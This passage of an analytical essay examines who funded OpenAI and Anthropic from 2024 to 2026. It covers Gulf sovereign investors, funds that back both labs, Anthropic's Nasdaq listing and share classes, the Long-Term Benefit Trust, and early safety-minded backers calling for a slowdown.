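SoftBank paid in three installments of $10 billion, in April, July and October. It took out a $40 billion bridge loan mainly to fund them, according to its *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). A bridge loan is a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with other funding. SoftBank put its total investment in OpenAI at $64.6 billion, for about 13% of the company. Having borrowed this much, SoftBank has good reason to want OpenAI to go public, because it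 could then sell its shares or borrow against them more easily.

### A smaller round and a postponed listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and announced the filing at once because, it said, "We expect it to leak" (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). In August, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027. In September, Altman said that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public".

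Instead, OpenAI sought up to $30 billion from private investors to fund it until the listing. It asked for a valuation of $1.4 trillion but lowered this to $1.25 trillion in October after some investors resisted, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). Investors from the United Arab Emirates were to lead the round with Coatue, an American technology fund. OpenAI was also negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE, so the Emirati investors may also have been securing OpenAI as a customer.

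OpenAI received the first $11 billion on November 6. Investors told Reuters that SoftBank and MGX had taken part. Reuters also reported that enthusiasm for AI companies had cooled over the previous month. Six days later, 24/7 Wall St. cited a CNBC report that the total had reached $15 billion, half the original target. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, expected the round to total no more than $20 billion.

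That was still a lot of money, but it was far less than OpenAI planned to spend. Deutscher cites a July report that OpenAI had committed to spending more than $665 billion on chips and data centers. All the money from its rounds since October 2024 would cover a little over a quarter of that. In early December 2026, OpenAI was still private and planned to list in 2027. It had cut its price by more than a tenth to satisfy investors, so it was in a poor position to reject any of them for their opinions.

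### Which kind of investor paid

The four rounds raised about $185 billion. The table lists Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft as strategic investors because they supply OpenAI with chips or computing as well as money, and SoftBank because it is also helping to build data centers for OpenAI.

| Round | Total | Known to come from strategic investors | Everyone else, and undisclosed amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
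| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $0.75 billion | $5.85 billion |
| 2025 | $41 billion | $30 billion | $11 billion |
| February and March 2026 | $122 billion | $110 billion | $12 billion |
| November 2026, so far | $15 billion | Not disclosed | $15 billion |
| All four | $184.6 billion | $140.75 billion | $43.85 billion |

Strategic investors therefore provided at least 76% of the money. The true share is higher, because the last column includes whatever Nvidia and SoftBank paid in 2024, Microsoft paid in March 2026 and SoftBank paid in November.

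Andreessen Horowitz, Khosla Ventures and Founders Fund, three possible backers of OpenAI, have leaders with a declared accelerationist position. None has published what it paid in these rounds, so their combined investment can only be guessed or given an upper limit. If they supplied all the institutional money in the first three rounds that no source attributes to another investor, they paid about $24.5 billion, or 13% of the total. That upper limit is certainly too high, since it leaves nothing for Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and dozens of others.

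A more realistic guess is that Khosla Ventures invested as much as each of the seven other investors of 2024 whose amounts are unknown, and that Andreessen Horowitz provided a fifth of the $9 billion that institutions added in March 2026. If the three firms also provided a quarter of the co-investors' $11 billion in 2025, which is a generous assumption, their total is about $5 billion, or 3%. On these assumptions, conventional investors, including Thrive and the Gulf funds, provided roughly a fifth. No safety-motivated investor appears on any of the lists that OpenAI and the press have published.

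These figures count promised money as paid and exclude both loans and shares that investors bought from employees. SoftBank's own total is $4.6 billion higher than the $60 billion counted here, partly because of these exclusions.

The result depends most on how one classifies SoftBank, which provided about a third of all the money. If one doesn't count it as a strategic investor, despite its data centers, the strategic share falls to 44%. If one counts it as an accelerationist because of its declared mission to build superintelligence, the accelerationist share rises from about 3% to about 35%.

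## Anthropic's largest private rounds, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic raised $111.5 billion in four funding rounds between March 2025 and May 2026. Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and the other early backers had invested $704 million, equal to less than 1% of that amount. The new shareholders included the governments of Qatar and Abu Dhabi, Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and dozens of firms that also owned part of OpenAI.

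### Four rounds in fifteen months

Anthropic announced the Series F (Anthropic, 2025) and the Series G (Anthropic, 2026). The figures for the other two rounds come from *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list of the company's main backers published by KSL. The Information also names Dragoneer and Greenoaks as lead investors in the Series H.

| Round | Amount | Post-money valuation | Part of the company sold | Led or co-led by |
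|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series E, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% | Lightspeed |
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Lightspeed |
| Series G, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% | GIC, Coatue, D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund, ICONIQ, MGX |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% | Altimeter, Coatue, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia |

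The four rounds together reduced earlier shareholders' percentage stakes by about a quarter. Based on the rough valuations available for 2021 and 2022, Anthropic had also sold about a quarter of itself in its first two rounds, for less than 1% as much money.

Sales explain most of the difference. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, went from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion that August and $14 billion in February 2026. This growth gave investors a financial reason to buy shares, whatever they thought about AI risk. A share bought in the Series E was worth about twelve times its purchase price after the Series H, ignoring any shares that Anthropic issued to staff and others in between.

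Anthropic's suppliers made separate commitments. By October 2026, Amazon had invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, according to KSL. In return, Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, about three times Amazon's maximum investment. Google committed up to $40 billion, starting with $10 billion in April 2026. Microsoft and Nvidia also invested. Anthropic included part of their money in the Series G without disclosing the amounts, so adding the suppliers' commitments to the rounds would count some dollars twice.

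Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) quotes one investor who described Anthropic's spending on computing as "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt. The whole Series H would have paid for about twenty months of computing at the rate Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026.

### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

In July 2025 Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a Slack message, which Wired obtained, that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. A year earlier, Anthropic had kept Saudi investors from buying FTX's shares in the company. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes the message's main argument.

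Amodei himself said the investment would "enrich dictators", which he called "a real downside". He also said it would give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over Anthropic, according to The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026). Even a shareholder without a vote can make a chief executive hesitate to criticize its government if he hopes for its money in the next round. Amodei had also written in 2024 that democracies needed to set the terms on which powerful AI entered the world.

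He wanted the money anyway because he thought the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" in available capital, and he wrote that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He thought a company could hardly operate on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success". He expected accusations of hypocrisy but treated them as a communications problem.

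This argument works only if Anthropic does enough good by leading to outweigh the harm of making dictators richer. Remmelt Ellen, who thought the company was speeding up a dangerous race, would count its lead as a harm too. Amodei could reply that the Gulf funds would have invested in frontier AI anyway, and they did buy shares in Anthropic's competitors. But Tallinn had used similar reasoning to justify investing in 2021, when he hoped to keep out investors who didn't care about safety, and by 2025 Anthropic was seeking money from governments whose values it openly opposed.

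Anthropic planned to limit the Gulf investors to narrow, purely financial stakes that gave them no leverage over its technology, according to Particle's *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*. Particle is a news aggregator, so it is a weak source for the exact terms. Such limits would keep a Gulf fund off the board and away from the models, but they would not stop the deal from enriching dictators. They would also do little to reduce the investors' soft power, which comes from Anthropic's hope of more money.

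### Qatar and Abu Dhabi buy shares

The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, joined the Series F about six weeks after the memo. Anthropic listed it among the round's "significant investors", and the fund invested again in the Series G. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had ignored.

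The National (2026) reported that the Abu Dhabi fund MGX co-led the Series G and took part in the Series H. Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched the fund in 2024, and its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser.

Two days before the Series G closed, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. That would be at most about 3% of the final $30 billion, and Anthropic could almost certainly have raised the full amount without MGX. Amodei couldn't have known this in July 2025, when the company was worth a sixth as much, but by February 2026 his claim that Anthropic needed Gulf money looked much weaker.

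Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, credits Abu Dhabi's MGX with a $20 billion gain when Anthropic listed. MGX reportedly invested less than $1 billion in the Series G, which would have had to grow more than twentyfold in nine months to produce that gain, so it must have invested much more than reported or held older shares. The shares Mubadala bought from FTX for $500 million in 2024 would have been worth roughly $20 billion at the Series H valuation, and the reported gain may include them. If so, most of Abu Dhabi's profit came from a purchase that raised no money for Anthropic.

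The Intercept accused Anthropic of a double standard. In May 2026 the company said in a policy paper that the US and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, and that same month it took more money from Abu Dhabi's MGX. The UAE bans political parties and a free press, and the research group Freedom House scores it 18 out of 100 for freedom. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, said Abu Dhabi's stake made Anthropic's case against authoritarianism look more like a cynical policy position than a sincere one.

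Anthropic declined to comment, but it could defend the distinction on the grounds that a small stake gives a government a return, while the best chips and models give it a new means of surveillance. The Intercept thought MGX probably had a small stake and limited influence. But it also found internet records suggesting that MGX and G42 had set up access to Claude for their staff. Press reports have linked G42 to spying on Emirati dissidents. The records point to ordinary customer accounts, which Anthropic could have sold to both companies without taking investment from Abu Dhabi.

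### Founders Fund joins the Series G

In February 2026, Peter Thiel's Founders Fund was one of five co-leads of Anthropic's Series G. It was the first firm led by a well-known opponent of slowing AI to help lead an Anthropic round. The Information had reported in July 2025 that the firm had committed more than $1 billion to OpenAI.

Neither side gave a reason in the announcement. Anthropic quoted executives from Coatue and GIC but nobody from Founders Fund, and did not mention the size of the fund's investment or any board seat, observer seat or other special right. The title of co-lead is a poor guide to how much an investor put in or how much power it has, since MGX had the same title and was reportedly discussing an investment of less than $1 billion.

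Anthropic could probably have left Founders Fund out of the round. It named 36 other investors besides Microsoft and Nvidia, and it raised well over the $20 billion the press had expected. Thiel's opinions were also public. A company that screened investors for their beliefs about AI could easily have done so here.

Anthropic may have wanted Thiel as an investor because he was a prominent conservative, whose backing could help a company at odds with the Trump administration, although nobody involved has given this as a motive. His firm, Founders Fund, was buying a stake in a fast-growing business.

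### Investors who stayed out

Anthropic did not list Andreessen Horowitz among the significant investors in its Series F or G, and Reuters did not include the firm in its October 2026 list of Anthropic's main backers. The firm may still have bought shares privately or through a pooled vehicle, as many smaller holders did, but there is no good evidence that it ever owned any.

Marc Andreessen had ideological reasons not to invest in Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, he accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning using regulation to protect a company from competitors. But his firm also co-led the OpenAI round that closed in March 2026, so loyalty to OpenAI could explain its absence from Anthropic's rounds just as well.

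Bill Gurley, another well-known venture capitalist, did not invest in Anthropic either. He told The Information that its conduct was the most aggressive regulatory capture he had ever seen, though the profile doesn't give this as his reason for not investing. *Norms fading, investors make bets on AI rivalry* (Torrence and Mascarenhas, 2026) notes that Thrive Capital backed OpenAI over Anthropic. Thrive, however, had led OpenAI's 2024 round and had worked to save Altman's job.

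None of these three is a clear case of a fund refusing to invest in Anthropic because it thought the company was too cautious about AI. Wei Dai's refusal in 2021 is much better documented, but he worried that Anthropic was not cautious enough.

Some investors who disliked Amodei's politics bought shares anyway. According to 凤凰网, existing shareholders complained in private that his campaign for stricter regulation was hurting both Anthropic and the industry. One Silicon Valley investor invested even after writing down, as an unusual risk, that Amodei might not really care about making money.

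### Funds that own both labs

Investors traditionally avoided backing two competitors, partly because start-ups show their investors confidential business data. Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported that this custom had ended just before the Series G closed. By September 2026, at least 95 investors held stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report. They made up about a third of Anthropic's investors and two-fifths of OpenAI's. The count includes people who bought shares from employees or earlier investors, so the labs did not choose all of them (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

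The overlap was even greater among Anthropic's lead investors. At least six of the seven firms that led its Series G also invested in OpenAI. The table lists these six and Sequoia.

| Firm | Part in OpenAI | Part in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Coatue | Shareholder | Led Series G, co-led Series H |
| D. E. Shaw Ventures | Co-led the round that closed in March 2026 | Co-led Series G |
| Dragoneer | Committed more than $1 billion in 2025 | Co-led Series G and H |
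| Founders Fund | Committed more than $1 billion in 2025 | Co-led Series G |
| ICONIQ | Shareholder | Led Series F, co-led Series G |
| MGX | Invested in 2024, co-led the round that closed in March 2026 | Co-led Series G, joined Series H |
| Sequoia | First invested in 2021 | Joined Series G, co-led Series H |

A fund that puts $500 million into each of two labs doubles its money if one fails completely and the other's shares quadruple. It doesn't have to decide which lab is better, let alone which is safer. A fund that passes up one may have to explain to clients why it missed the best investment of the decade.

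Holding stakes in both labs is hard to reconcile with the belief that Anthropic is responsible and OpenAI reckless, because it means funding the lab the investor fears. An investor who wants AI to advance as fast as possible can fund every competitor, so Founders Fund's investments in both are consistent with Thiel's opposition to a slowdown. They are just as consistent with wanting a return, since the other firms in the table also invested in both labs without declaring any such view.

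Divesh Makan, a partner at ICONIQ, said that leading the Series F reflected "our belief in their values" and in the team's ability to shape responsible AI. He may have meant it, but ICONIQ also invested in OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had left over safety. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, gave mostly commercial reasons. One of its executives praised Anthropic as the leader in business AI and mentioned safety alongside performance and scale.

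Investors can also value safety for commercial reasons, without worrying about human extinction. In *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026), an investor describes a 2023 dinner at which Amodei's body twisted as he talked about the dangers of AI. The investor was impressed, partly because he thought language models would never succeed unless people could trust them.

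A few shareholders invested to support responsible AI. The Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation bought what ImpactAlpha's *In a dangerous world, impact investors look for the alpha* calls a tiny stake. Chris Jurgens of the Omidyar Network said they wanted to help make the core technology safe. Their stake was much too small to affect who controlled Anthropic.

### Beliefs or votes

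Anthropic may have accepted these rounds because it no longer cared what its investors believed, or because it had found a better safeguard and could take money from almost anyone, as long as they got no power over the company in return.

A dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 showed how little power the investors had. Anthropic insisted on restricting military uses of Claude, and the Defense Department responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk", which could have forced military contractors to stop using its products. The six investors Mathews spoke to were divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position, while Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company money.

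Among the largest shareholders, Lightspeed and ICONIQ contacted other investors to look for a way out. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, and declined to take Anthropic's side, according to a Semafor report that Mathews cites.

That August, investors were still complaining that Amodei ignored even experienced technology executives on the Pentagon dispute. Several said they had almost no influence over him. At a private meeting with investors and advisers earlier in the year, a director had suggested a publicity campaign about AI's benefits, such as new drugs, and Amodei immediately refused. Anthropic later ran a World Cup advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones, ifeng.com (凤凰网) reported.

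These episodes support the view that Anthropic relied on limiting its investors' control. It had denied voting rights to FTX in 2022 and later to Amazon and Google, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust kept other shareholders from choosing most of the board. The investors' opinions also mattered less because their stakes were small. According to Shopifreaks, even prominent firms such as Menlo, Lightspeed and ICONIQ held a few percent at most. Nothing suggests, however, that Anthropic gave Founders Fund weaker rights than ICONIQ or Coatue because of Thiel's views.

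The timing also counts against the idea that better safeguards changed Anthropic's mind, because the trust and the non-voting shares already existed when it ruled out Saudi buyers in 2024. It evidently thought some owners were unacceptable even without power. In the 2025 memo, Amodei proposed limits on Gulf investors, but he justified the change by how much money they had. The safeguards made it less risky to stop choosing investors by their values, and the need for capital gave Anthropic a reason to do so.

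Voting control does not protect a company from investor pressure if it has to keep raising money. Eric Ries, an entrepreneur who has advised Amodei on corporate governance, said Anthropic's dependence on expensive chips and data centers gave investors enormous power, because it had to keep them happy to get more funding. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had ample cash and some 300 investors, so any single fund had little of this power. But its commitments to buy computing capacity were about six times its cash, and if its sales fell short, it would need more money from many of those investors at once.

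## Anthropic's stock market listing and its early backers, 2026

On June 1, 2026, a few days after its Series H, Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the other early backers had owned shares that were hard to sell. The listing gave those shares a daily price and ready buyers, but left their owners with almost no control over the company.

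### What Anthropic sold, and to whom

Two days before trading began, Anthropic and some existing holders planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A day later, Anthropic (2026) raised the price to $83 and the number of shares to 980 million, evidently because demand was strong. The banks that handled the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million. The table gives the final figures that Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20.

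| Shares sold at $83 | Number | Amount | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New voting shares | 1,103 million | $91.6 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing voting shares | 24 million | $2.0 billion | Holders who sold |
| New non-voting shares, sold privately | 313 million | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |
| All | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion | |

The seven founders appear to have been the only existing holders who sold. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that each sold about 3.38 million shares for roughly $280 million, and together these sales account for the whole 24 million. Tallinn and the nonprofit that received Moskovitz's stake therefore sold nothing in the offering, though they may have sold some shares privately beforehand.

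Seven technology companies bought the non-voting shares: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, Micron and a subsidiary of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that lists a bot as co-author, the first five already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Micron makes memory and TSMC makes chips for the whole industry.

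Only about $13.5 billion of the $26 billion was new money, because Google and AMD had already promised the rest. Google paid about $10 billion, which cut the financing it still offered Anthropic from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and it paid $2.5 billion of that early. Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of shares, also supplies Anthropic with equipment and has offered to lend it money to help pay for that equipment.

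Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, more than 900 times what it raised in its Series A. Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026.

Anthropic could still decide which companies took part in the private sale, but it no longer had much say over who owned its voting shares. In 2024 it had kept Saudi investors from buying FTX's stake. From November 19 a Saudi fund could order shares through a broker. According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, Nasdaq also said that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 index on December 21. Funds that track the index would then have to buy the stock, whatever their managers thought of AI.

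### Five classes of shares

Anthropic can be indifferent to its new owners because their votes count for so little. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five classes of stock in the prospectus, the document that explains a share offering to buyers. Three of them carry no claim on the company's value and exist only to assign votes.

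| Class | Who holds it | Vote on general matters | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One vote a share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None, but it elects most of the directors | No |
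| E | Employees other than the founders | None, except on certain limited matters | No |

Shareholders decide nearly everything by general vote, including the election of three of the seven directors. The Class F share alone is enough to win any such vote. Anthropic can issue billions of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1% of the general vote, so the dilution that shrank earlier investors' stakes does not affect the founders' control.

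The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would normally mean losing control. But the Class F share has no economic value and is separate from that equity, so, according to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% of the equity and still take part in the controlling vote.

If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

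Founders of technology companies often keep control in this way. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's structure is unusual in having a trust, which keeps the founders from choosing most of the board.

The investors gave up a seat on the board in exchange for the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that shortly before the listing, holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. Ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the trust chose the other four. The founders' share now determines who fills the three seats outside the trust's control, so Razavi or any other investor can sit on the board only if the founders or the trust choose them.

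In September, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve voting control for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The shareholders had good reason to agree, because a listing would make their shares much easier to sell, and holding one of seven board seats had not given them much influence over Amodei anyway.

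### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and who can overrule it

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. The company's outside lawyers explained the reasoning that October in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, and they wanted people with no financial stake to choose the directors of a company that built it. The trust would elect a minority of the board at first and a majority over time. According to Zinner, it has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, though one of those seats needs additional approval.

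The trust has places for five trustees. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they choose their own successors. Four were in office at the time of the listing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
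- Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely when Anthropic first filed it, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. An economist or a physicist can judge whether a company is taking reckless risks, but the trustees depend on others to tell them which risks are serious, and most of the people best placed to advise them work for Anthropic.

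The trustees cannot stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. The company's prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise directors and replace those who ignore them. The new directors can then replace the chief executive. Loops adds that Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give its directors a chance to object.

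Critics have doubted for years that the trust could use even this power against shareholders' wishes. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end it. In October, loops found no supermajority rule in the company's charter and concluded that it was probably in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

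Mowshowitz reads the structure adopted for the listing differently. He thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as their share lasts, and that they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Once enough founders have left for the share to lapse, the trust will run the company. If he is right, the power to override the trust has moved from the investors to the people who work at Anthropic.

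For someone worried about AI, this is probably an improvement. A pension fund has no reason to protect a trust that delays a profitable model, while many of Anthropic's employees joined because they cared about safety. But employees also have a lot of money at stake, with options and other stock awards worth over $270 billion at the first day's closing price (Cameron, 2026: *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*).

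OpenAI's staff had no vote when the board fired Sam Altman in 2023, but they got him reinstated within five days by threatening to leave. If Anthropic's trustees angered both the founders and most of the staff, they would probably have to back down too, whether or not a formal rule allowed them to be overruled. The trust is most likely to matter when employees are divided, or when they side with the trustees against the founders.

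### What a small shareholding is worth in votes

A shareholder with 1% of the Class A stock has 1% of 49.9%, or about 0.5%, of the general vote. This vote elects three directors, and the founders together can outvote everyone else on all three. The shareholder has no vote on the four directors the trust elects.

The holding would have more voting power in two unlikely cases. If the founders are deadlocked, their 50.1% of the vote is cast in proportion to the Class A votes, so a 1% holder in effect has 1% of the general vote. The same happens if the founders' share lapses. The trust would still elect most of the board in both cases. Anthropic warns buyers in the prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

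Forbes.kz reports that Anthropic made Tallinn a billionaire. If his shares were worth $1 billion at the first day's closing price, which Cameron gives as $97.17, he would own about 10.3 million of them. Cameron values the whole company at $1.27 trillion, which implies about 13.1 billion shares. Amazon, Google, the other business partners and Anthropic's own charitable fund hold about a third of these as non-voting stock, which leaves roughly 8.5 billion Class A shares.

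| Value of the stake at $97.17 | Shares | Part of Class A | Part of the general vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10.3 million | 0.12% | 0.06% |
| $5 billion | 51 million | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| $10 billion | 103 million | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The figure of one billion dollars may well be too low. Anthropic closed its first trading day at about 1,270 times the valuation that Wei Dai remembers from the Series A. Dilution has reduced the earliest investors' percentage stakes by about two-thirds, judging by what happened to FTX's stake and by the size of the later rounds. On these very rough figures, each dollar invested in the Series A had grown to about $400.

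Tallinn would have needed to invest only about $2.5 million, or 2% of the round, to own $1 billion of stock in November 2026. A lead investor usually contributes much more. He also bought shares in the second round and may have sold or given some away since, so his stake could be any of the sizes in the table, all of which carry negligible voting power.

Tallinn had less than 1% of the general vote even on the most generous of these assumptions, but this probably reduced his influence only slightly. In 2021 he could argue for a director who shared his concerns because the founders needed his money and respected his opinion. By 2026 they had raised $117 billion from people who had not asked for such a director.

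### Moskovitz and Tallinn ask for a slowdown

On the day of the listing, the New York Times published a statement in which Moskovitz said he had invested for the sake of safety. He also told Anthropic and its competitors to "slow down and stop racing", according to the text Jacobine reproduced. The newspaper noted that he was distancing himself somewhat from the company.

Anthropic had already partly answered in its prospectus. As Mowshowitz understands it, the company will let outside evaluators work inside its offices, but will slow down in other ways only if the whole industry does. This is reasonable if a lab that paused alone would lose the lead to a more careless one. It also means Moskovitz cannot get what he wants by persuading Anthropic alone, however much he invested.

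Tallinn went further in December, telling the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" unless humans kept AI under control, according to Dina. He said that AI was improving exponentially because it was helping to build more AI, and that "that process needs to stop". He added that people could keep using existing models during a moratorium. The Trump administration had stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, which he called a step in the right direction.

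Shareholders rarely congratulate a government for keeping their company's best product off the market. Tallinn also wants to stop the use of AI to build better AI, which Mowshowitz describes as Anthropic's core business plan. Mowshowitz says Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. A shareholder who wanted to stop it would be asking the company to give up the strategy it had just presented to the public.

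Some critics quoted by the BBC dismiss dramatic predictions about AI as advertising for the product, and others think the largest developers want rules that protect their lead. Tallinn's proposed ban on training is a little vulnerable to the second criticism, because Anthropic could keep selling Claude without paying to develop its successor, and no new competitor could catch up. But investors had valued the company at more than a trillion dollars because they expected it to grow, and it had promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing. A ban would almost certainly reduce the value of Tallinn's shares, so his call for one is better evidence of his beliefs than anything he said when he invested.

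### What the returns may pay for

Moskovitz is the largest funder of AI safety nonprofits, so people in that field have an interest in what happens to his old stake in Anthropic. The stake was worth billions of dollars by the time of the listing, but a spokesman for him and his wife, Cari Tuna, would not name the nonprofit that received it in 2025. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the nonprofit will spend the money on AI safety, the couple's other causes or something else.

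Tallinn can now sell shares to fund his donations, although early shareholders often have to wait some months after a listing to sell. A $1 billion stake would pay for 24 years of grants by his Survival and Flourishing Fund at its 2024 rate, or about two and a half years at ten times that rate. The faster rate makes more sense for someone who expects a catastrophe soon.

The sum is small compared with the labs' budgets. At the rate Anthropic was spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026, $1 billion would have lasted about nine days. Safety research and political campaigns cost far less than training a model, and a good law could affect every lab at once. But Tallinn cannot match the industry's spending, and would have to find work that achieves a lot for each dollar.

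The same listing could produce much larger gifts from inside the company:

- The founders' shares were worth about $142 billion on the day after the listing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, so their 80% pledges come to about $114 billion. The pledges are not legally binding.
- Anthropic put 846.8 million non-voting shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. They were worth $70 billion at the offering price.
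- The research firm Hill.com estimated that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million each, as Cameron reports, and some of them support effective altruism.

Most of this money is not committed to AI safety. If a twentieth of the founders' pledges and the Public Benefit Fund went there, it would come to around $9 billion, more than 200 times what Tallinn's fund gave in 2024. The founders and employees of a frontier lab might then be the largest donors to AI safety, ahead of the people who hoped to restrain such a lab.

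### When gains from the race pay for warnings against it

Tallinn and Moskovitz helped to start Anthropic, which they now want to slow down, and its success is paying for their campaign. Someone who thinks frontier AI may kill everyone can fairly object, since the money to warn people about the AI race exists only because Anthropic grew quickly, and it increased as the race sped up.

One version of the objection is that an organization expecting to receive Anthropic shares, or money from their sale, may hesitate to demand a law that would halve the shares' value. Wei Dai feared this effect on his own judgment when he declined to invest. If Moskovitz, Tallinn and Anthropic's employees all become major donors, much of the AI safety field could depend on the share price of a single company that it is supposed to watch.

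Owning the stock doesn't seem to have silenced the two donors, since both publicly asked for something that would probably lower its price. But they were already rich and famous, while a small research group with one large grant has much more to lose by offending its donor. Donors can reduce this pressure by selling their shares early and giving cash for several years at a time, which would also protect the grants from falls in the share price. Anthropic's shares fell by 8.5% on their second day, to $88.91, which would have taken $85 million off a $1 billion stake.

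Another version of the objection concerns the investment's effect on the AI race. Defenders can reply that Tallinn can't undo his 2021 decision, so he should now spend the proceeds as well as he can. That is a sound argument for donating the money, but it doesn't show that he was right to invest, which depends on whether Anthropic would have found other backers. If it would not have, he would have to weigh all his later donations against the effects of having started another frontier lab.

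The policy could also mislead people who copy it. An investor who plans to give the profits to AI safety can justify buying shares in almost any lab, including the most reckless, because a larger return always means a larger donation. To avoid this, the investor would have to compare the harm done by each dollar invested with the good done by donating the returns. Anthropic's earliest investors had returns of about 400 to 1, so the harm would have to be very large to outweigh the good. Someone who bought at $83 in November 2026 could not expect a return close to that, and most of the money from the listing went to Anthropic.

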